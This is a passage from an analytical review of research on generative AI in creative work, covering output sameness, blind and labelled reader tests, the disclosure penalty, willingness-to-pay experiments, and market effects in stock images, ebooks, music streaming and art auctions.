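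Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found it weaker than it looked. They sorted the metaphors by what each one compared time to and found more than two groups. They also objected to the original study's baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, because two answers about time will naturally resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles a recipe.

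The baseline affects how much sameness we can attribute to models. Suppose models' answers to the same request have an average similarity of 0.8, and their answers to unrelated requests 0.2. If a varied group of people answering the same request would score 0.7, only 0.1 of that 0.6 gap is peculiar to models. Schaeffer and colleagues found some extra sameness against a stricter baseline, but they don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

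Comparing models with people on the same task avoids this problem. In the ten-noun test that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used, GPT-4 repeated the same words far more often than people did. This is strong evidence that one older model's output is repetitive, although listing nouns is a very different task from writing a story.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the claim that only changes to training can fix the problem, since they reliably got more varied answers by changing the prompt. Albalak and colleagues got larger gains with a method they call creative priming. They argue that training a model on its successes defeats the purpose, because a rewarded answer becomes more likely to recur and so stops being new. Instead, they train a small separate model to write short guidance for each request, and leave the answering model unchanged. With this guidance, four commercial models gave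 between 4.5 and 10 times as many distinct answers as before. Answer quality, as scored by another model, rose slightly.

Much of the sameness therefore seems to be a default that the right guidance can change. Distinct answers are not necessarily good literature, though, and a model that judges quality may have the same preferences as the models it judges. The default also matters because most people never see the other answers. If millions of users type a short request and accept the first result, they will keep getting similar stories, no matter how varied the model's output could be.

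### Copying, recombination and rules

The evidence is against the strongest form of the derivative claim, that every output copies particular works. Most books in the tests were barely recoverable, and image models often produce pictures far from anything in their training data. But some models have stored whole novels, so developers can't call copying a fluke. An author as famous as J. K. Rowling has much more reason to worry about this than most novelists do.

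The claim that models only recombine existing elements has its best support in small image models, where a formula built from patches of the training images closely predicts individual outputs. By the end of the generation process, these patches are only a few pixels wide, so the resulting images could still be very original. Nobody has a comparable theory for novels or songs. Evidence from very small language models suggests that their continuations are about as close in meaning to earlier writing as ordinary human prose is.

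The patch theory offers some support for the claim that models search within a form's rules and never change them. A model that only recombined patches, trained only on paintings finished by 1860, could put any existing brushmark anywhere, but it could never make a kind of mark that was missing from all of them. It could still cover a canvas with the loose dabs found in sketches, which would take it some way towards Monet. Networks with attention fit the theory less well, so they may be less limited. The sameness of model stories also fits the claim, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because better guidance removes much of it. None of these studies tested whether a model could establish a new style and keep working in it, so the claim remains possible but unproven for art.

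## What audiences prefer and what they will pay for

A story can be new and still bore people, so comparing it with training data doesn't show whether anyone wants to read it. Researchers study demand in three main ways. They ask people to choose between unlabeled human and AI works, compare ratings of the same work under different labels, or require people to give up money or time for a work. These methods can give different results for the same work. A reader might pick an AI-generated story in a blind test, rate it lower after learning that AI wrote it, and still pay as much as anyone else to find out how it ends.

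### Choosing without labels

In a blind test of AI prose, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each passage of up to 450 words, the writer got twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

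The 28 writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared human and AI passages in unlabelled pairs, though no writer judged their own work. In one task they chose the better-written passage. In another they also read the author's original and chose the closer imitation. For a second round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each, leaving out the original passages used in the test.

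They report the results as odds ratios. If readers pick the AI passage with probability p, the odds of their picking it are p ÷ (1 − p), and the odds of their picking the human one are (1 − p) ÷ p. Dividing the first by the second gives:

odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means that readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that they preferred the human passages. The squaring makes preferences look stronger than they are. If readers choose the AI passage 75 per cent of the time, they choose it three times as often as the human one, but the odds ratio is 9. The table therefore gives both figures. (For the prompted models, the percentages come from applying the formula to the published ratios.)

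| Model | Readers | Better written: odds ratio | AI chosen | Closer in style: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Writers | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted only | Public | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Trained on the author | Writers | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained on the author | Public | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the writers' verdict on the prompted models as a six- to eight-fold preference for human work, but the writers chose the human passages only about two and a half to three times as often. This preference was still clear, but the extra training reversed it. The public slightly preferred the AI prose even before that training, choosing it 57 per cent of the time. However, members of the public hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1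 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for the prompted passages, compared with 0.41 for the writers. The 57 per cent therefore doesn't reflect a shared taste for AI prose.

The extra training seems to have worked mainly by removing habits that the writers disliked, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but 3 per cent of those from the trained models. The writers chose a prompted passage less often the more confident Pangram was that it came from AI. That link largely disappeared after the training. The trained models beat the human imitators on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, although the lead was clearly larger than chance for only 21. The imitations were no better for authors who had published more.

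Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have earned about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. But the model's cost covers only raw text. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave out the cost of turning it into a coherent novel, which may be most of the work. Neither the writers nor the models had to think of a plot or sustain one beyond 450 words.

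The human competitors were also imitators, so readers who preferred the AI version of Rushdie preferred it to a graduate student's imitation, not to Rushdie's own writing. This matters for the argument that established authors will keep their market despite competition from AI. In Richard Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that AI books would do little harm to established authors like Agatha Christie but could keep the next Christie from getting noticed. Chakrabarty and colleagues think their results suggest that established authors could be harmed too, since a model can now copy a distinctive voice. But many people who buy a new Rushdie novel presumably want one that Rushdie wrote, and a blind test can't measure that preference because it hides who the author is.

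All three models date from 2024, so the prompted results probably understate what current models can do. In March 2026 The New York Times published a blind quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI ones. The readers chose to take part and the newspaper picked the passages, so the exact figure means little, but it is close to the public's 57 per cent.

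Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had already reported a similar result for poetry in 2024. Readers rated ChatGPT's imitations of poets such as Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot above the poets' own work, and did slightly worse than chance at guessing which poems were which. PYMNTS's *AI Verse Tops Human Poetry in Reader Study, Rattling Creative Markets* describes the AI poems as accessible and crowd-pleasing. Accessibility is a merit, but a short test favours it. Someone who spends two minutes on a poem by Eliot and two on an imitation will probably get more out of the easier one, but may not after rereading both for a year.

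### The disclosure penalty

*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports three studies in which listeners enjoyed AI-generated songs, and even preferred them, but changed their preferences when they learned how the songs were made.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports 16 experiments that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran between March 2023 and June 2024 to test how labeling writing as AI-generated affects readers' ratings. About 27,000 participants read poems or stories written by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT was the writer and others that a person was, then asked them to rate the work's quality and creativity and how much they enjoyed it. Since everyone in a comparison read the same texts, any difference in the average ratings came from the label or from chance.

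Labelling creative writing as AI-generated lowered its ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7. The researchers changed the narrator's perspective, described the AI in more human terms, and presented the text as a collaboration between a person and a model, but nothing they tried reliably reduced this small penalty.

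*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early account of the project, described two experiments. In the first, 1,383 people read short pieces about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the *Mona Lisa*, and the label made no meaningful difference. In the second, 1,342 people read poems about impermanence, regret or memory, and those who thought a poet had written them gave higher ratings. The later paper treats the first experiment as a pilot and leaves it out of the average because half of its texts were non-fiction, though including it would barely change the result. The early finding of no effect therefore applies to a particular sort of text and casts little doubt on the other 16 experiments.

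Raj, Berg and Seamans think perceived authenticity explains the penalty. Readers who saw the AI label found the writing less authentic, and this difference statistically accounts for much of the fall in their ratings. But the influence could run in either direction, as in the research on how makers feel about their AI-assisted work. A reader who has already decided a poem is poor may call it inauthentic for that reason. In some of the experiments, readers' guesses about how much effort had gone into the text accounted for the penalty at least as well as perceived authenticity did.

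If people rate work labeled as human above work labeled as AI, the AI label might be lowering ratings or the human label might be raising them. Researchers can tell which only if they include a group that sees no label. MIT Sloan describes a study of persuasive writing, such as advertisements, that made this comparison. Naming the source raised people's opinion of work in which a person had been involved and left their opinion of AI work unchanged. The researchers called this "human favoritism". If the same is true of fiction, an honest AI label would do a publisher little harm, and a believable human label would be valuable. The finding may not apply to fiction or poetry, though, because few readers expect an advertisement to express the writer's own feelings.

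The 16 experiments ended in June 2024, when chatbots were still fairly new to most people. Raj, Berg and Seamans leave open whether the penalty will shrink, last or reverse as AI writing becomes common. In their early poetry experiment, people who were very familiar with tools like ChatGPT penalized first-person poems somewhat less, but the evidence was weak.

### Revealed mind

A label can change how a poem feels even when its words stay the same. Dillion and colleagues suggest that this happens because the label can take away the sense of a maker's mind, or "revealed mind", that made art seem authentic to people in their studies. Psychologists divide the minds that people perceive in others into agency (the capacity to think, intend and control) and experience (the capacity to feel). Readers who believe that a widow wrote a poem about an empty house can look for both her grief and her reasons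 for choosing each image, but most stop looking for these if they believe a model wrote it.

Dillion and colleagues contrast this account with older ones that emphasize the artist's physical contact with a work or control over the result. They think contact and control matter mainly as signs of a mind. Newman and Bloom found that people value an original for its history and for the artist's physical contact with it. But in 2021 the art collective MSCHF mixed an Andy Warhol drawing with 999 forgeries and sold all 1,000, so no buyer could know whether Warhol had touched their copy. The work was still powerful because the idea behind it was clear. Control was similarly limited in Benediktas Gylys's *Portal*, a pair of large screens that connect passers-by in different cities by live video. Gylys has no control over what people do in front of the screens, but they can still see what he meant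 by the work.

On this account, a work needs more than a human maker to be authentic. Audiences object when an artist tells a story that belongs to someone else, and some listeners regard gospel music as authentic only if Black artists perform it. An invented memoir of poverty has a human author, but it misrepresents that author's experience. So a label that only certifies human authorship would leave out much of what people mean by authenticity.

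The account also suggests that an AI label should hurt a work most when the work implies an experience that a model presumably hasn't had. A first-person poem about regret does this more than a third-person poem about somebody else's regret. In the early poetry experiment, the penalty came mainly from the first-person poems, most clearly in ratings of enjoyment. But when Raj, Berg and Seamans compared first-person and third-person prose, the difference was weak and appeared only for enjoyment. In another of their experiments, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people, as the account would suggest, but it was about as large for stories about animals. These results give the account only patchy support. Readers may look for a mind behind any story, including one about animals.

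### Human work beside AI work

Comparison affects how strongly people react to a label. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. In the first, 119 people rated 28 pictures, half randomly labelled as human-made and half as AI-made. The pictures with AI labels scored 0.18 points lower on average, and 0.45 points lower for how expensive they looked. More than 70 per cent of participants said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

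In the second experiment, each person saw only one kind of label. The AI label still lowered ratings of skill and expense, but the gaps in ratings of qualities such as colour and complexity mostly disappeared. Even so, 87 per cent of the people who saw only AI labels considered the vast majority of the pictures to be art. In other experiments with pictures, people have similarly shown a clear bias when they see both kinds together and often none when they see only one.

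Horton and colleagues then tested whether people rate a human painting as more creative after seeing an AI one. They showed people two paintings in turn. In the groups they compared, they always labelled the second painting as human-made and labelled the first as either AI-made or human-made. People rated the second painting as more creative when the first had an AI label. The effect appeared among 789 people who saw the same two paintings, and again in a representative US sample of 709 people who saw a wider range. So AI pictures could make human ones seem more creative, at least when both are clearly labelled and people see them together.

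In one exercise, the participants also estimated what the paintings were worth. They valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent lower than art labelled as human-made, according to Columbia Business School. This figure isn't comparable with the average penalty for writing, which is a tenth as large. A story's rating can't fall far from 5 out of 7 before it implies that the story is terrible, while a price estimate can drop from $1,000 to $380 without implying that the painting is bad. Price estimates may also reflect what people think a gallery could charge, so someone who likes an AI picture might price it low because they expect others to look down on it.

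Horton told Columbia Business School that artists at a fair should remind visitors that much of the art on the online marketplace Etsy is made by algorithms, while theirs is made by hand. His experiments suggest this would raise visitors' opinion of the work, but they don't show that visitors would pay more. Artists who disclose some help from AI lose part of this advantage, because people rated pictures labeled "collaborative" below those labeled human-made and above those labeled AI-made.

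### Paying with money and time

In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 people, mostly students, and 72.9 per cent said they would pay more for human-made work. But respondents only answered yes or no, and they didn't have to spend any money.

Abel and Johnson tested what people prefer when their choice has a price. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans online and introduced them to Jason Brown, an acclaimed short-story writer. Everyone then began reading the same story, which GPT-4 had written in Brown's style, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half the participants were told that GPT-4 had written it, and the other half were led to believe that Brown had. The story broke off just as the professor began to answer an email from a student who had used AI for an assignment.

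To measure how much people wanted to read the rest, Abel and Johnson gave everyone a 50-cent bonus and asked for the most they would give up to see the ending. They also asked how many minutes, up to six, people would spend copying out text for it. A computer then chose either money or time and drew a price at random. Suppose the ending is worth 20 cents to a reader and she offers that much. If the computer draws 12, she pays 12 cents and reads the ending. If it draws 31, she pays nothing and doesn't read it. She does best by offering what the ending is worth to her, because offering 35 cents could leave her paying 31, and offering only 10 could make her miss the ending at a price of 12.

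The AI label lowered the story's ratings by 0.28 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average rating in the AI group was lower than about 61 per cent of the ratings in the other group. Ratings of authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit fell most. But the two groups offered almost the same amounts of money and time for the ending, with average offers differing by 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes. People who saw the AI label also spent only about 2 per cent less time reading the first part. Abel and Johnson conclude that a professed bias against AI may be a poor guide to what people will pay.

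The data also fit a less surprising explanation. Readers who liked the story more offered more for the ending, about 4.8 cents for each standard deviation in their ratings. At that rate, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would lower the average offer by only about 1.3 cents. The experiment's margin of error was roughly two cents either way, so it could easily have missed a drop that small. The result rules out a large premium for Brown's authorship, but it doesn't show that readers ignored their opinion of the story when deciding what to pay.

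Abel and Johnson also asked participants whether a different author would have changed their offer. About 37 per cent said they would have paid more for human writing, mostly because they find it more meaningful or care about writers' livelihoods. Within this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, yet offered about as much for the ending. The study may have missed a real drop in offers, because the group had only about 240 people and the expected drop was again just a couple of cents, so the result is weak evidence of hypocrisy.

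Stopping the story halfway makes the test unusual. Someone who has read half of a murder mystery may pay for the solution even if they don't think much of the author. Whether people start a book matters more to a novelist, and these participants had all been paid to start. They also decided in private, risked no more than 50 cents and judged only one story, which was about AI. The label also changed what some of them expected to happen, since those in the AI group were more likely to predict that the professor would use AI himself and be happier with the result.

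### Bidding for pictures and mugs

Auctions of physical objects avoid some of these problems. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, planned laboratory auctions for 240 people. They first looked for human and AI pictures whose origin people couldn't guess, so that bidders who learned the origin would be reacting to that information and not to a visible difference in quality. Their 2025 paper, "No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production", reported no sign of the preference for human work that some had hoped would protect the people who make it.

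As with the story, the test could have missed a modest premium. The plan divided the 240 bidders into four groups of 60, and the bids of those who knew a picture's origin had a standard deviation of about £2.33. With groups of that size and bids that varied that much, an experiment has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of about £1.20 in average bids, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A smaller premium could still matter to an artist who sells cheap prints.

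Timo Heinrich joined them for a larger experiment, described in *Valuing AI Art* (2026). They planned to recruit 1,068 people from the general public and give each £12 to bid with. Some would bid on small art prints and others on mugs printed with haikus. The human pictures came from art students, a university archive and a museum in Bremen, and the AI ones came from Midjourney. The human haikus were out of copyright, and Claude wrote the AI ones. Each bidder would see either only human-made items or only AI-made ones, and would know which.

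The highest of four bidders wins the item but pays the second-highest bid. This rule encourages honest bids for much the same reason as the random price does. If a mug is worth £4 to a bidder and her strongest rival offers £3, she wins by bidding £4 and pays £3. Bidding £6 would change the outcome only if the rival's bid were between £4 and £6, and then she would pay more than the mug is worth to her.

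With 252 people in each group, the new experiment could detect a difference in bids of about 58 pence. The economists predicted that an AI label would lower bids for both the prints and the mugs. *A Silver Lining* (2026), a notice from the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), announced the resulting paper in July but gave no findings.

### Where a premium could appear

The findings on ratings and on payment may not conflict. A penalty of a few per cent on a 50-cent bonus or a £3 print comes to pennies, and the payment experiments were too small to detect it. But a penalty that small doesn't explain why some people, such as buyers of portraits and handmade furniture, pay far more for human work than for a machine's version.

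The type of good probably affects how much buyers care about human origin. Someone who buys the ending of a story mainly wants to know what happens, whoever wrote it. A print stays on a wall for years, so its origin has more time to matter. Yet the laboratory bidders seemed indifferent to the origin of pictures too, perhaps because the pictures were anonymous and the researchers could print them again. Such pictures offer neither exclusivity nor contact with a particular person, two of the main reasons anyone might pay for human origin. In Imas and Mandel's auctions, being the only copy raised the value of a human print much more than that of an AI print.

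Abel and Johnson also point out that people might pay more for a human story in public, to show that they support writers. In their experiment and in the planned online auctions, people made their offers in private. Other people will see or hear about a signed print in a living room, a concert ticket or a wedding poem, so the buyer has a reason to care what they think of its origin. This would help painters and performers more than thriller writers, whose readers mostly buy and read alone.

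Payment experiments have also tended to show each person only one kind of work. Horton and colleagues found that people value a human painting more when they see it after an AI one, so a shop that displays labelled human and AI books together might produce a larger premium for human work than any of these tests. A shop without labels would produce a smaller one, because readers would choose as they do in blind tests, and members of the public in Chakrabarty's study preferred the trained models' prose 70 per cent of the time.

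A lower price could outweigh a preference for human work. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that buyers might accept work they know is AI-generated because it can be so much cheaper. As in the pricing model, a reader who prefers human authorship will still buy an AI novel that seems just as good if the price difference is larger than her preference is worth to her. Abel and Johnson's participants and the auction bidders didn't have to choose between human and AI work, because each could only buy one kind or keep the money.

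## What happened in markets that let AI work in

In real markets, buyers can choose between human and AI work, though they often don't know which is which. Markets for stock images, books, music and fine art have accepted AI work for long enough to provide some evidence. Supply, consumption and creators' income have to be measured separately, because a streaming service can receive a million new songs that nobody plays, and total sales can rise while most artists earn less.

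### Stock images

The most careful study, *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025), exam ​ines a marketplace with almost half a billion images and videos. Its customers are mostly businesses, bloggers and journalists, who might need a picture of a woman filling up her car for an article about petrol prices. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would accept AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Artists had to label these images, and those who lied risked losing their accounts.

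Goldberg and Lam compared 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand terms, such as "Starbucks". For legal reasons, the marketplace kept AI out of pictures that feature real brands. Demand for pictures might have changed even without AI, so they used the brand terms to estimate that change. Suppose monthly output rises from 40 to 90 images for tennis balls and from 40 to 50 for Starbucks. Subtracting the Starbucks increase of ten from the tennis-ball increase of 50 gives an estimated AI effect of 40 images a month.

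This method works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they roughly did before the announcement. The method would exaggerate the harm to human work if photographers switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing coffee shops. Goldberg and Lam checked for this by giving more weight to the brand terms whose pictures least resembled the others, and got similar results.

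They estimated most effects on a logarithmic scale, where a coefficient of b means a change of e^b − 1. The coefficient for new images is 0.786, an increase of 119 per cent. Their introduction gives the increase as 78 per cent, and *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) repeats that figure. The table converts the 2025 coefficients with the formula above and adds newer estimates from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026).

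| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| All active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Artists posting non-AI images | −22% | −29% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

AI images expanded this market but also took customers from other images. Some of the artists missing from the fourth row may have switched to AI instead of leaving. Competition can't explain the whole decline, because output of non-AI images had already fallen by about 14 per cent in the six months before the policy took effect. Some artists apparently gave up or held back in anticipation of the policy.

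The marketplace charges the same for every image and pays the artist 33 per cent, which comes to $1 per image on a plan that offers ten images for $30. An artist's income therefore depends on how many images they sell. Dividing the change in sales by the change in the number of artists gives a rough estimate of how sales per artist changed. For artists still posting non-AI images, sales per artist fell by about 12 per cent in the 2025 estimates and hardly changed in the 2026 estimates. For all artists, including AI users, sales per artist fell by 22 per cent in the 2025 estimates and rose by 24 per cent in the 2026 estimates. So non-AI images clearly earned less in total, but it is uncertain whether the typical artist who kept posting them earned less.

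Quality rose by 10 per cent overall and by 2 per cent among non-AI images, probably because weaker artists left. But "quality" here is a program's prediction of whether a picture would sell, based on sales before AI arrived, so it doesn't account for new sorts of pictures that buyers may have come to want. To measure variety, Goldberg and Lam turned each picture into a vector and measured how widely the vectors spread. The spread grew by about 6 per cent because AI images filled areas that earlier pictures had left empty. The 2026 estimates also show that AI images cluster heavily, while artists working without AI have moved into niches.

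Two other studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of picture and on whether prices can change. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examined Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art. After the launch of a prominent image model, illustrators who hadn't taken up AI posted less, and their work lost viewers. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs consistent characters and style from panel to panel, which was hard to achieve with the model.

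*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studies a Chinese platform where customers commission art, after a leaked model made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce. It reports that prices fell 64 per cent, orders rose 121 per cent and revenue rose 56 per cent. These figures are inconsistent as percentages, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36 per cent of the price would bring in 20 per cent less revenue. They are consistent if they are logarithmic coefficients, which would mean that prices fell by about 47 per cent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 per cent. An artist who could finish three commissions in the time one used to take would then have earned more, while one who still drew everything by hand would have had to accept about half the old price.

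### Books

Amazon's monthly ebook releases rose from about 100,000 before ChatGPT to over 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, ran an AI detector on previews of about 48,000 of these books. It found almost no AI text in books from 2022, but some in more than 60 per cent of releases by late 2025. That share is about what one would expect if people had kept writing 100,000 books a month and AI accounted for the rest.

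Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so they had to infer what the new books were worth to readers.

1. They counted each book's ratings, which closely track sales where both are known.
2. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so they used the growth between February and April 2026 to estimate how many each book would have six years after release.
3. They assumed that a book's share of readers reveals how much readers value it.
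4. They removed the AI books and calculated how much worse off readers would be.

The result is a change in consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. When most people read none of the books in question, their formula reduces to roughly:

gain = (1 ÷ (1 − a))^(1 − σ) − 1

Here a is AI books' share of all reading of that year's new releases. σ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if a new book draws readers mostly from other books rather than from other activities, such as watching television. With σ at 0.443, AI books raised the surplus from new ebooks by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure implies that a was about 12 per cent that year, although AI books made up more than half of the new titles.

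The 7 per cent depends heavily on σ, which Reimers and Waldfogel took from their earlier work on book reviews. At 0.75 the gain is 3.2 per cent, and at 0.25 it is 9.8 per cent. The calculation therefore relies on an assumption, not a measurement, of how far AI books draw readers away from human ones. It also leaves out the time people spend searching through three times as many titles. The estimate has fallen since January 2026, when Reimers and Waldfogel projected an eventual gain of a quarter to a half. An NBER summary, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), put it at roughly 5 to 10 per cent, and the latest abstract, for *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain with the words "only modestly".

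Most of the gain came from middling books. AI books received about 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month, and the 200 most popular releases in each category and month were no better than before. Well over half of the ratings gap arises because less successful authors are more likely to use AI. Authors who were already publishing before 2023 have released more books since then, but their higher output is weak evidence about their income.

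Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) had better data on income for *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, because one of the five biggest publishers supplied daily Amazon sales. They ran the full text of 14,419 novels, nearly all self-published, through a detector. It flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in 20 per cent of the novels. These books earned 11 per cent of the revenue, and their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by spring 2026. The most successful took in $643,000 before Amazon's cut.

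In seven of eight genres, novels with no detected AI text published in 2025 also earned less on average in their first 90 days than those published in 2023. The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI arrived latest and revenue per book rose by 35 per cent. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this pattern "dilution".

Their most striking comparison, that the catalogue grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold, is weaker than it looks because their sample contains no books from before January 2023. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would have been 13 times as large after 13 quarters as after one. The 90-day comparison avoids this problem, but it has nothing like the brand terms to show what would have happened without AI. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell. Authors who started using AI left the no-AI group, so the averages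 for 2023 and 2025 may cover different kinds of writers. Reimers and Waldfogel studied all kinds of ebooks and found that the number and readership of human-written ones stayed about the same.

The same sales data show that derivative work, in the everyday sense, can sell well. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of each bestseller consists of runs of at least five words that also appear in one to five other books but nowhere in a huge sample of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases made up 42 per cent of the text in AI bestsellers, 37 per cent in self-published bestsellers without AI and 19 per cent in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. Among the AI books, those with more of these phrases earned more. The overlap doesn't prove that a model copied any particular book, and the bestsellers written without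 AI had nearly as much of it.

None of these novels included a disclosure to readers about the AI text. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text to it but doesn't share this information with shoppers.

### Music

Most public data on AI music comes from Deezer. It began detecting AI tracks in January 2025, when it was receiving about 10,000 a day. The table combines reports from Music In Africa, *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*, Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) and PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

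| Reported | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams | Fraudulent share of those streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% | up to 70% |
| Spring 2026 | – | 44% | under 3% | most |
| July 2026 | about 90,000 | over half on peak days | 1–3% | up to 85% (in 2025) |

If the highest fraud rates are right, real people listening to AI tracks accounted for about 0.15 per cent of all streams in November 2025. By July 2026 that share may have tripled or not grown at all, while uploads rose by about 80 per cent.

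Fraud also explains many of the uploads. A song that suddenly gets a million plays attracts attention, so fraudsters upload thousands of songs and have bots play each one a modest number of times. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties this way. Deezer believes fraud is the main motive behind most AI uploads, so the number of uploads is a poor measure of how much AI music people are seriously offering to listeners. According to PCWPlus, Deezer now deletes AI tracks used for fraud and those nobody has played for six months.

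A few AI acts have found real audiences. The Velvet Sundown, a 1970s-style rock band, appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and had more than a million monthly listeners by July. Its profile named four musicians who didn't exist. After weeks of suspicion, whoever ran the account rewrote the profile to call the band a synthetic music project. Many listeners probably found the songs on playlists, and Spotify counts anyone who plays one track in 28 days as a monthly listener. If a million people each played three songs a month, and Spotify paid about $4 per thousand plays, the band would earn $12,000 a month. That would be a good income for one person using a music generator, but a poor one for four musicians who also had to pay a manager and travel costs.

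Chart positions can also mislead. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's country download chart, which took only about 3,000 sales. Jacub's number one on Spotify in Sweden is better evidence of popularity, because that chart counts streams. But a professional team wrote and produced Jacub's song with AI, so its success doesn't show that a fully automated song would do as well.

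Musicians have so far lost little streaming income to AI on Deezer, which excludes fraudulent plays when it calculates royalties. A service that missed those plays would pay the fraudsters from the same pool as human musicians. Streaming figures also leave out commissioned work such as advertising jingles and hold music, where AI may already have replaced composers without any public record.

### Fine art

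In November 2024 Sotheby's sold *A.I. God*, a portrait of the computing pioneer Alan Turing by the humanoid robot Ai-Da, for $1.08 million. A few months later, Christie's held its first auction devoted to AI art, despite an open letter from about 6,500 people asking it to cancel. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) reports that the sale made $728,784, of which 38 per cent came from a single work by Refik Anadol, who already had an international reputation. Half of the 28 lots that sold went for about $10,000 or less, and eight sold below Christie's low estimate. Six other lots had no reported bid, including one that Christie's had valued at $180,000 or more.

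A robot painted one lot during the auction, adding a square inch for every $100 bid. Bidding stopped at $8,190, leaving a small handprint on a mostly empty canvas.

An auction price depends on the two people who want the work most. If two collectors would each pay a million dollars for the robot Ai-Da's portrait of Turing, it will sell for about a million, even if nobody else wants it. They may also be paying for a milestone, which later works can't repeat. In 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, by the French collective Obvious, as an early AI artwork for $432,500. A companion picture sold for $25,000 at Sotheby's the following year. Such sales are therefore almost no guide to what an illustrator's pictures are worth, with or without AI.

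Human authorship was a surprisingly large part of what these auctions sold. Van Heerden points out that Christie's headed its lots with an artist's name and year of birth, not the name of a model, and that many of the digital works came with a physical object such as a tapestry or an oil painting. Not all of the artists used generative models in the current sense. Harold Cohen, for instance, spent decades writing his program's drawing rules himself.

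In 2026 a cropped Monet, presented as AI art, sold for $40,000. This was van Meegeren's forgery in reverse, because the false label removed a famous painter's name from his own work. The buyer either believed the label and thought they were buying a machine's picture, or knew it was false and was buying a souvenir of the prank. Either way, they weren't paying for the image alone, because anyone can print that part of a Monet for a few dollars.

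### Replacement and unused supply

Stock images are the clearest case of AI work replacing human work. Buyers could see which images were labeled as AI-generated, and all images cost the same, so anyone who cared even slightly about human origin could have chosen a human picture. Enough buyers chose AI images to cut sales of the others by more than a quarter. They must have either found the AI pictures more suitable or not cared who made them. This is strong evidence against a human premium for pictures bought to illustrate a web page, but much weaker evidence against one for portraits or novels.

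AI has added enormously to the supply of music but very little to listening, nearly the opposite of what happened with stock images. The low listening figures don't establish that people dislike AI music, because the two markets differ. Wendel reports that Deezer's filter has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, whereas the stock marketplace let customers find AI images through an ordinary search. Listeners also happily replay old songs, while buyers of stock images prefer pictures that nobody has used before.

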